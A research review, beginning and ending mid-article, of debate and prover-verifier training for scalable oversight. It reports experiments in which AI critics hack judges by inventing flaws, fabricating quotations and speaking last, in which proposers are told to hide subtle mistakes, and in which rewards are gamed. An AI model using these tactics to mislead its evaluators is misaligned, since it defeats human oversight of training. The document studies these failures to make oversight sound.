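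| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise these peaks by saying that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap:

(74.74 - 72.63)/(77.30 - 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 0.45

Compared with the model trained against the judge alone, the model trained by debate would solve 21 more problems out of 1,000, and the model trained with the answer key would solve about 47 more. The 47-problem gap excludes the improvement from training against the judge alone. Since the model began slightly below 66.7%, that training produced more than half of the improvement that the answer key made possible.

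The 45% is quite uncertain, as combining the published intervals gives a range of roughly 15% to 75%. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

The choice of peaks may also favour debate. For each run, the researchers picked the stretch of training with the best validation accuracy. Judging from the intervals, that stretch contained about 1,600 graded answers for each debate run and 3,200 for each run with the judge alone. With 1,600 answers, the standard error is about one percentage point. A run that stays near its best for a long time has more stretches that could score unusually high by chance, so part of the two-point gain could be luck.

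Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because finding the peak requires labels. A developer without labels sees only the reward, which kept rising in the judge-only run while accuracy fell, so the developer would have no reason to stop. Under debate, a copy of the model from late in training was about as good as the best one, so stopping late did little harm. Comparing the runs at their peaks therefore makes the judge-only run look better than it would in practice, because it assumes the developer knew when to stop.

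The two runs also differed in training speed, which complicates this result. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter, and only about half of each batch went to training on solutions. At any given step, the proposer in a debate had therefore probably been under less optimisation pressure than one facing the judge alone, and slower training would by itself delay judge hacking. The natural control would be a single-player run at the lower rate, but they don't report one. Slow training doesn't easily explain why accuracy under debate levelled off above the lone judge's peak and stayed there, but it may account for some of the difference in MCC.

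### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate worked only after the researchers restrained the critic. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy collapsed during training in preliminary runs without a word limit. When a critic wins almost every time, right and wrong solutions both receive almost no reward, so training hardly favours the right ones.

They attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic reads the solution and adapts its attack, whereas the proposer must write a solution that survives any attack the critic chooses. The word limit offsets this advantage but covers only the visible critique, so the critic can still reason privately at any length.

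Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar training curves and peaks. At 150 words the critic argued more aggressively, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers think that debate training with current models and protocols probably produces a critic that hacks the judge by default, unless some rule constrains the players.

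Even with the limits, the critic did not learn to review solutions honestly. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. This happened whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against them. Many critiques correctly pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped. Others quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these won a few votes but seldom a majority.

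In one late exchange, the task was to find every x for which log₂x, 1 + log₄x and log₈4x form a geometric sequence. The proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic alleged a "single, outcome-changing error" in how the solution treated a first term of zero. The judge worked through that case, confirmed both answers and dismissed the objection. This judge could reason at length, and a calculation could settle the objection.

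After training, the researchers keep only the proposer's first answer, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the solutions improve. In their post, they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They admit that the actual critiques fell short of this, since the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against the solution.

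Finding a workable limit took some trial and error on problems with known answers. On a task without labels, developers would still notice from the rewards if a critic won nearly every game, but they could easily miss one that won slightly too often by misleading the judge.

Earlier projects used other safeguards. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) let debaters quote as much of a hidden text as they liked and was ready to penalise long quotations, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had both debaters speak at the same time, so that neither could tailor an opening speech to the other's. Simultaneous speeches are harder to arrange in a proposer–critic game, because the critic must read the solution before criticising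 it.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The number of turns mattered more with the weakened judge, which was limited to short replies without private reasoning. MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with the judge alone. Validation accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary judge and a single critique. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal.

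The rebuttal did not restore the weakened judge's accuracy. Its MCC started lower than the ordinary judge's and declined about as fast as the ordinary judge's did with one critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This is plausible because a judge that makes many random errors slows learning but still favours right answers on average, whereas a falling MCC can mean that the proposer is learning to exploit particular errors.

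The arguments were poor. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge when there was no rebuttal. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read a rebuttal, and the proposer's first solutions were also better.

Here too, differences in how fast the solutions train could explain part of the ranking. The program picks at random which turn to train, so the first solution gets the whole batch when the judge is alone, about half when there is a critique, and about a third when there is also a rebuttal.

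### Are the players still improving?

A stable win rate in self-play can mean that both players have stopped learning or that both are improving at the same pace. *PyTAG* (2024), a study of AI players for tabletop games, reports that win rates in self-play stay close to 50% in most games and give little insight into progress. Cross-play addresses this by matching players saved at different points in training. The table gives invented win rates for a proposer.

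| | Early proposer | Middle proposer | Late proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Middle critic | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Late critic | 40% | 50% | 60% |

When the proposer and critic come from the same training stage, the proposer always wins 60% of the time, so self-play results alone would show no change. But the proposer's win rate rises across every row, because later proposers do better against the same critic. The rate drops from the top to the bottom of every column, because the critic improves too.

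Kenton and colleagues ran this check on debates with a 100-word limit, matching each player with opponents from 5% of training earlier and later. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither player showed a consistent trend or clear cycling. This fits with validation accuracy, which levelled off around 40% of the way through training, and suggests that the players had largely stopped learning rather than just cancelling out each other's progress.

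The check covers only close neighbours, so it could miss a slow cycle. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, points out that a player can be strong against recent opponents and still vulnerable to an older style. Arnesen and colleagues had every saved model debate every other. Because some answers are easier to defend, they ran each question twice with the sides swapped. They then turned the results into Elo ratings like those in chess. The equivalent for the DeepMind game would be a tournament in which every saved proposer plays every saved critic.

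In both kinds of tournament, a win means only that the judge approved, not that the winner was right. A critic that improves in cross-play may have found better objections or better ways to mislead the judge, and it still takes an answer key to tell which.

### Players instructed to mislead

The researchers also tested whether the game could correct players that set out to deceive. They instructed the proposer to reach a wrong final answer and hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning. Its accuracy started much lower than usual, but training with the ordinary judge raised it to a peak similar to the usual one, with or without a critic. Debate again reached a higher peak accuracy and kept the judge more accurate.

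The deception could be clumsy, as one early solution shows. The task was to find the smallest positive integer n for which n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, are different. The proposer tried a few sets of consecutive values, found that none worked, and answered 1,024 anyway. That answer is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. The correct answer is 4,096. The judge miscalculated the eighth root and at one point took 1,024 to be the known answer, but it then recalculated and ruled against the proposer.

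Later in training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally. Kenton and colleagues suspect this was the easier way to win. In the single-player runs with the weakened judge, judge hacking developed more slowly under the misleading prompt, perhaps because the proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore it.

Training did not correct a dishonest critic. The researchers instructed the critic to attack right answers and defend wrong ones, and paired it with the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted them. The critic kept doing this because the reward encourages it to attack right answers, although it also discourages defending wrong ones. The judge's verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate, though the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

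The researchers call this a relatively mild stress test, since the models were following a prompt and had no learned tendency to deceive. They have not yet tested models trained to mislead. In their post, Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned players could collude to fool the judge, and that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. They intend to start with models that do not collude and to train them in a way that gives them no reason to start colluding.

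### Alternatives that worked less well

Simpler changes to single-player training did not prevent judge hacking. In one, the judge had to pick the better of two solutions to the same problem, which Kenton and colleagues had hoped would make a wrong solution easier to spot. The proposer hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In another, the proposer had to write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics.

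Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or that used a frozen critic, did about as well as the judge alone or worse. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Optimising the critic added little in the best-of-N experiments, which is evidence against this, but a proposer in training can move further from its usual answers, to ones whose faults a frozen critic misses. However, the paper gives few details about the frozen critics, and they may have been poor from the start.

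Training a critic is also difficult, even with an answer key. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the proposer and used the correct answers to reward the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well on new problems when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict.

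The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong solutions, but it had trouble convincing the judge that they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its first assessment too rarely. Carro and colleagues observed that weaker AI judges failed to correct themselves through debate, which would fit the second explanation. If the judge is the limiting factor, a better critic will help only up to a point. This could partly explain why debate levelled off below the ceiling.

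### How far the result carries

Nobody yet knows why debate kept the judge accurate. The simplest explanation is that the critic exposed the proposer's tricks until they stopped working, which fits the absence of fake assessments. But a critique may also help merely by giving the judge something to check, regardless of what the critique says. The judge kept reasoning carefully under debate, whereas its replies became short and superficial when it worked alone. One way to separate these explanations would be to give the judge critiques written for other solutions. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents or how these appear in individual solutions.

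The gap between training and validation rewards was much smaller with an AI judge than with the answer key, and the contrast grew when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. The model's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at solving them. The researchers attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the model a habit that it uses on every problem.

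The oversight problem was also fairly easy. The proposer trained by debate solved about 75% of the problems at its peak, while the judge could solve 67% unaided. This gap was far larger in Elasky and colleagues' puzzle experiment. The Gemini judge and players also had similar architectures and training data. A person judging a far more capable system, or an older model judging a much stronger one, might fail in ways that would not appear in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent experiments in which the critic misled the judge even as the proposer's answers improved.

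Mathematics also makes the judge's work easier, because a calculation can refute a false objection. The researchers expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise on tasks without a definite answer, which are the tasks they want to use debate for. They mainly hope that accurate rewards will stop models from learning to cheat in general, for instance by altering the tests their code has to pass, but the experiments measured only final answers to mathematics problems.

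For tasks such as open-ended research, Kenton and colleagues propose replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. This audit would be less secure, because the more powerful judge may also be fooled, as the gold-standard judge was in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

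## Other training runs: better answers beside a misled judge

Two years before the DeepMind run, Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't see. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The reward for a speech was the judge's confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

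Training raised the debaters' win rate against an average opponent from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, a gain that researchers at Anthropic had looked for in an earlier project and not found. Consultants trained in the same way won the judge over in half of their cases, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' win rates with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that worked on one judge.

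Refutation contributed little to these results. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read two opposing consultants who had not seen each other's case, compared with 77% in debate and 68% with one consultant. Debates with one round of speeches, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two rounds. The judge seems to have benefited mostly from seeing quotations on both sides.

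The researchers supplied both answers, so training could only change how well the debaters argued for them. In later experiments the proposer writes its own answer, and the answers can then get better while the verdicts get worse, or the reverse.

### A critic that learned to condemn every solution

A team in MATS, a mentored research programme in AI safety, saw this happen in 2026. The proposer and the critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition maths problems. The game had either two turns, in which the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied, or four, in which each then spoke once more. For comparison, the team trained one proposer against the judge alone, which they called consultancy, and another with the answer key (RLVR).

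The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both games led to higher final accuracy than consultancy and lower than RLVR, as the team had hoped. But after about 50 training steps in the four-turn game, the judge's verdicts agreed with the answer key much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. Carro and colleagues cite the work for both the proposer's improvement at mathematics and the hacking of the judge.

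In the transcripts, the critic misled the judge by condemning every solution in strong language, calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof whether or not this was true. In the four-turn game, it also learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then declare it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The team repeated the experiment with the players' own model as the judge. This judge classified answers almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little, and the different kinds of training gave similar accuracy. It also rejected more correct answers as training went on, but the increase was slower and smaller.

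These are early results from a single random seed. The team had refined the prompts for debate more than those for consultancy and had no run with a frozen critic, so the size of debate's advantage is uncertain. The players had only 768 tokens per turn. Kenton and colleagues think the team had to weaken the proposer this way because the model could already solve most of the problems. Some of the improvement in all the runs may therefore come from the model learning to fit mathematics it already knew into the token limit.

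### The last word and the critic's payoff

The MATS team blames two features of its rules. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, and it speaks last.

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts a correct solution 90% of the time when the critic concedes and 60% of the time when the critic makes up a flaw. Under this payoff, the critic earns 0.1 on average by conceding and 0.4 by making up a flaw.

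A critic with the last word can fit its attack to the solution, which Kenton and colleagues emphasise, but it can also make an accusation that nobody answers. A rebuttal should prevent that, but the four-turn game let the critic speak again afterwards. The critic's early concession made this worse, because the proposer used its only reply when there was nothing to rebut.

One repair the team suggests is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. In the example above, making up a flaw earns the critic 0.3 more than conceding. If the proposer exposes half of the made-up flaws, the penalty has to exceed 0.6 to make conceding the better choice. But someone must decide whether a flaw was made up. If the same judge decides, it will rarely penalize a critic that has fooled it, and the proposer will have a reason to call every critique spurious.

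The other suggestion is to have both players give their final statements at the same time. The proposer would then at least have a closing statement, but the critic could still save its accusation for the end. A rule that closing statements may only address points already raised would prevent this, if the judge enforced it. The team doesn't know whether such changes would make the game robust or just expose subtler failures.

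Arnesen and colleagues' debates had a safeguard that the MATS game lacks. Their judge had to choose between two answers, so it could not reject both, however harsh the speeches were. The MATS team found this format hard to use when the debaters write their own answers, because the debaters often proposed essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about trivial details.

### How a harsher judge can still teach

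The proposer still learned from a judge that rejected most of its right answers, probably because the MATS team compared each proposer's reward with the average over eight debates on the same question. Training could therefore favour a solution even if all the rewards were low. Arcadia Alignment likewise says of its best-of-N experiments that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's signal remains informative on average.

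The table gives an invented example in which half of the answers to a question are right. As the critic learns to attack everything, the judge accepts fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

| | Early judge | Harsh judge | Judge that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a right answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average reward in the group | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
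| Right answer compared with the average | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer compared with the average | -0.2 | -0.1 | 0 |
| Verdicts that match the truth | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The harsh judge rejects 70% of right answers, but its rewards still push the proposer towards right answers, about half as strongly as before. In algorithms that also divide by the spread of the rewards, the push weakens by only about two fifths. Once the judge rejects everything, right and wrong answers get the same reward and the push disappears.

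Suppose that training with the harsh judge raises the share of right answers from 50% to 70%. The pass rate is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 24%, compared with 60% under the early judge. Anyone who used the pass rate as a score would conclude that the model had become much worse, even though the game, used as a reward, had improved its answers. Only 48% of the verdicts now match the truth, partly because there are more right answers for the judge to reject.

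Low acceptance also limits what the proposer can learn, because its reward comes from the judge's votes and it never sees the underlying probabilities. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the proposer learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. Take a group of four right and four wrong answers with one vote on each. The early judge gives all eight the same verdict about 1% of the time, and the harsh judge does so about 16% of the time. If acceptance falls to 3% for right answers and 1% for wrong ones, the proposer learns nothing from 85% of the groups, although the judge still accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones. Averaging eight votes per answer, as the DeepMind researchers did, would reduce this to 27%.

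A vanishing reward signal explains why a proposer would stop improving, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit. In those runs, the few remaining rewards may have favoured worse answers, or training the critic may have made the proposer worse at mathematics, since both players used the same weights.

### When the average ranking misleads

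Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training on noisy rewards in general. For a question that the model gets wrong with probability p, they derive how p changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, the same gap that Fiedler measured. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative; if J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. In the invented example, J falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0, so wrong answers should still die out under the harsh judge, but more slowly.

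Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python and randomly corrupting the unit tests' verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The speed of learning also matters in practice, because training time is limited. *Checking the Checkers* reports scores from these experiments with J at 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were correct. So a judge that is too harsh may do somewhat less damage than an equally uninformative one that is too lenient, which is mildly reassuring about a critic that attacks everything.

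Some evidence also comes from errors that nobody added on purpose. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on ordinary test suites that accept some wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average. The share of wrong programs that passed drifted down in one of the three model families studied and stayed flat in the other two, even in a run twice as long.

Random errors and fixed test suites are easier cases than a critic in training. The theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. It also applies to each question separately, and a judge that favors right answers on average may still favor wrong ones on some questions. Suppose that on half of the questions the judge accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On the other half, the critic has a convincing false objection to the right answer, and the judge accepts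 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The acceptance rate is on average 20 percentage points higher for right answers, but training makes the model worse on the second half of the questions.

Some wrong answers may also score far higher than the rest. *Checking the Checkers* describes an arithmetic experiment in which the checker credited wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The average error rate at the start therefore poorly predicts the result of training, because the model can learn to produce the few wrong answers that score higher than right ones.

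By this reasoning, the MATS critic's attacks on right and wrong answers alike were a fairly benign form of judge hacking. A critic that objected persuasively only to right answers could harm the proposer more while lowering the judge's measured accuracy less. The critic that DeepMind instructed to mislead the weakened judge was closer to the benign case, since the proposer's peak accuracy hardly fell.

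Even when the proposer's answers improve, self-play trains the same model to write the critic's lies. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to study how this affects deception outside the game.

### Training the prover-estimator game

In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives probabilities instead of seeking a rejection, so in theory it has no reason to reject everything. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train this game in *When Debate Fails*, presented at an AAAI symposium.

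Guan and Hou started both players as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and trained them on questions about long stories. A stronger commercial model took the place of the human judge. It checked the last subclaim several times and ruled by majority vote. After every batch, Guan and Hou trained the critic to bring its probabilities closer to these rulings. They updated the proposer only every fifth batch, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the critic had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

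They match the theory's assumptions with what they observed:

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The critic's probabilities are accurate | Its errors fluctuated and did not steadily shrink |
| Small doubts about subclaims cause only small doubts about the claim | Subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| Each player adapts to the other | The proposer barely changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
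| The final ruling is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't translate into strategies that models can learn by this kind of training. Their abstract also says that the players converged on strategies that exploit the critic's weaknesses. Their measurements support a more modest conclusion. The proposer's KL divergence from the original model, which shows how far its outputs have moved, was almost flat, so the proposer had hardly changed and had not learned to exploit the critic. It was updated only once every five rounds, for a total of about 20 updates in at most 100 rounds of training.

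The proposer may also have had little to learn from. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the critic gave every subclaim a probability near 0.5, although it could read the story. A critic that always answers 0.5 is equally wrong about every subclaim, true or false, so the proposer's reward for finding the critic's mistakes is nearly the same whichever subclaim it chooses. A judge that rejects everything creates a similar problem.

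Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the study's limitations. They also tried an 8-billion-parameter model, which took four days to complete 120 iterations and did no better. None of the debates was deep enough to test hidden flaws, the problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the game to address. The study shows that small models can fail to learn this game at all, but it doesn't show how capable models would play it.

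### Why the MATS and DeepMind runs differ

The MATS and DeepMind runs are easier to compare because both trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker, frozen judge. The proposer improved in both, but the judge stayed accurate for much longer in DeepMind's main run.

| | MATS run | DeepMind main run |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the players' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
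| Problems | MATH, mostly within the model's normal ability | Harder competition problems, about a third of them unsolved at the start |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No comparable limit |
| Visible critique | At most 768 tokens per turn | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic |

The last row shows that the critic speaking last cannot be the whole explanation. DeepMind's critic also spoke last and gained only when the judge rejected an answer.

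Kenton and colleagues emphasise that MATH was too easy for the Qwen model, both as proposer and as critic. They also used more capable models and trained all of the weights. Easy problems could well encourage false criticism, since they give an honest critic few errors to find. If the proposer is right on 90 of 100 problems, a critic that exposes every error and concedes the rest wins 10 times. A critic that attacks every answer, and persuades the judge to reject half of the right ones, wins 55 times. If the proposer is right on 70, the totals are 30 and 65, so the advantage of false criticism falls from 45 wins to 35. The token limit made the MATS proposer less accurate than this at first, but it also limited the critic's reasoning, and finding a real error takes more reasoning than claiming that a proof is incomplete.

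Critique length is the best-supported explanation for the difference. DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge in preliminary runs without a word limit, so harder problems and stronger models were not enough to keep the verdicts accurate. The MATS critic could write several times as much as the DeepMind limits allowed. The judge's strength matters too, since the MATS team's stronger judge took longer to mislead and DeepMind's weakened judge was easily swayed. Running the MATS games with a 100-word limit on critiques would show how much of the difference is due to length alone.

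## Games that train the critic or verifier with an outside check

The judges in the runs above stayed frozen, so they had the same weaknesses at the end of training as at the start. In other games the evaluator learns too, and can adapt when the answers change. To learn, it needs feedback on when it was wrong, which comes from an outside check such as an answer key, a program that runs the code, or a lookup in an encyclopedia.

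### Helpful and sneaky proposers

OpenAI tried an early version of this on grade-school math problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to score solutions written by a much larger model. The verifier acted as the judge, but the researchers retrained it in every round. The larger model earned rewards for solutions the verifier scored highly, which had to be right when it played the helpful proposer and wrong when it played the sneaky proposer. The game had no critic, and the sneaky proposer supplied mistakes for the verifier to learn from.

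Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier started from its original weights and learned to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the proposers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong according to the answer key.
2. The larger model also started from its original weights and trained in both roles against the new verifier.
3. The researchers added its solutions to the verifier's examples for the next round.

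The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested it by training new sneaky proposers that shared no weights with the helpful one, under three different reward rules. When the verifier had a hundredth of the proposer's computing power, none of these attacks worked after the first round, even with 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until the fifth round. A verifier as large as the proposer didn't become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because such similar models can easily predict each other's mistakes.

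These tests cover three attacks with a limited budget. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that soundness, the guarantee that a verifier rejects false claims, has to hold against every prover, not just on average. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an idealised game has this property, but they have no guarantee that training reaches such an equilibrium.

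The results depended on the reward rule. When the rule put giving the assigned kind of answer ahead of being convincing, later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The game also made solutions easier for people to check than training for correct answers alone did. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. When the researchers trained the model only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors made more mistakes. After the game, the contractors judged the helpful proposer's solutions about as well as they judged solutions from before training. But they missed more of the sneaky proposer's errors in later rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study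 with design flaws.

The helpful proposer solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to let one model find the answer and another explain it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, had to rewrite the solver's work for the verifier without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which knew the correct answer, argued for a different one. The verifier again learned from the answer key.

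The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the original game | 22.3% |

The last row probably exaggerates the benefit. That model had to write its proof without working on the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge this could be another main cause of its low score. They used small, older models and didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. But the sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had improved.

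A faithful translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, so on the 43% of problems the solver got wrong, it presents a wrong answer in a tidier form. The design therefore avoids the loss of accuracy but relies heavily on the verifier to catch wrong answers.

### Planting errors for a critic to find

An answer key shows whether a whole solution is right, but not which step went wrong. Labels for single steps are expensive, so *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to produce them. The proposer turns a correct step from a solution into a wrong one. The critic reads the problem and the solution up to that step, and decides whether the step is right.

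Suppose a step correctly calculates that a train covers 60 × 2.5 = 150 km, and the proposer changes the result to 140. A third model, the solver, then finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver reaches the correct answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. If the solver recovers from the altered step even once, the researchers discard the pair. When the error counts, the critic gains a point and the proposer loses one if the critic catches it, and the scores are reversed if the critic misses it.

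This check needs the final answers but no new step labels. Because it is strict, the labels it produces should be fairly clean, but the critic gets no practice on errors that the solver sometimes recovers from. The method still relies on some human labels, since both players started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned their roles from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong.

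After two rounds of the game, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a benchmark of errors in mathematical reasoning, and from 71.0% to 75.8% on the PRM800K test set. The third benchmark, DeltaBench, contains much longer reasoning than the critic's training data. The table shows the two kinds of step separately.

| Benchmark and stage | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Average |
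|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| PRM800K, after two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench, before the game | 45.9% | 64.0% | 54.9% |
| DeltaBench, after two rounds | 68.2% | 52.8% | 60.5% |

On DeltaBench, the average improved only because the critic accepted more correct steps. It also accepted more wrong ones, which raised its false-positive rate from 36% to 47%. Its verdicts still became more informative overall, since the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates grew from 0.10 to 0.21. But if accepting wrong work is the worse mistake in training, as Elasky and colleagues argue, the result is mixed on the material where the critic had to generalise.

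The critic was still useful as a guide. Chen and colleagues had it check each step while another model solved a problem, and that model rewrote any step the critic rejected. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 78.0% to 83.0% on MATH500, a subset of the MATH problems. A majority vote among five solutions reached 82.0%, and the two methods together reached 85.2%.

### Why the opponents should be evenly matched

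After one round, the critic was much better than the proposer, which fooled it only 13.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained on games between these two, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then matched the newer proposer with the older critic, and the proposer fooled it 32.5% of the time. Training on those games brought the critic's accuracy to its final 77.7%.

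The way they built the training data offers a partial explanation. The critic wrote four critiques of each planted error, and training compared those that caught it with those that missed it. If all four agreed, there was nothing to compare. Assuming for simplicity that every error is equally hard, all four critiques would agree on 57% of the errors for a critic that catches 86.8% of them, and on 22% for one that catches 67.5%. An uneven match therefore leaves most games with nothing to train on. That alone would only slow learning, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic also overfitted to the games.

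*Seirênes* (2026) uses the reward to address uneven matches. Its adversary writes misleading hints for a model that solves problems, and the adversary's reward is the amount by which a hint lowers the model's success rate. If the rate falls from 90% to 30%, the reward is 0.6. If the model solves a problem only 10% of the time without the hint, the reward is at most 0.1, so the adversary gains little by targeting problems the model already usually fails.

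Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, guarded against a risk raised by Irving and colleagues, that a critic forgets how to catch errors it learned to catch earlier. Half of the critic's training examples were correct steps, and the other half were errors from current and past versions of the proposer. A rule-based program decided whether a planted step was wrong by comparing its numbers, nouns and operations with a reference solution. This program may reject a valid step that takes a different route from the reference. Juneja and colleagues report that models guided by the trained critic solved 3.4 percentage points more problems on average than models guided by the best earlier critic of this type, but the individual scores in their main comparison suggest a gain of about 2 to 3 points.

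### Checking one claim at a time

A biography or a computer program has to meet many requirements rather than match a single final answer, and checking all of them can take a lot of work or be impossible. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to choose which requirement to check.

Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to prompt s meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct if it meets every requirement, so that the product of all these values is 1. Since each value is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

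$$\prod_{c} R(s,a,c) = \min_{c} R(s,a,c)$$

One failed requirement makes both sides 0. The proposer should therefore maximise the expected value of this minimum. Finding the minimum by brute force would mean checking every requirement, so a critic picks one that it expects to fail. The critic tries to make R as small as possible while the proposer tries to make it as large as possible:

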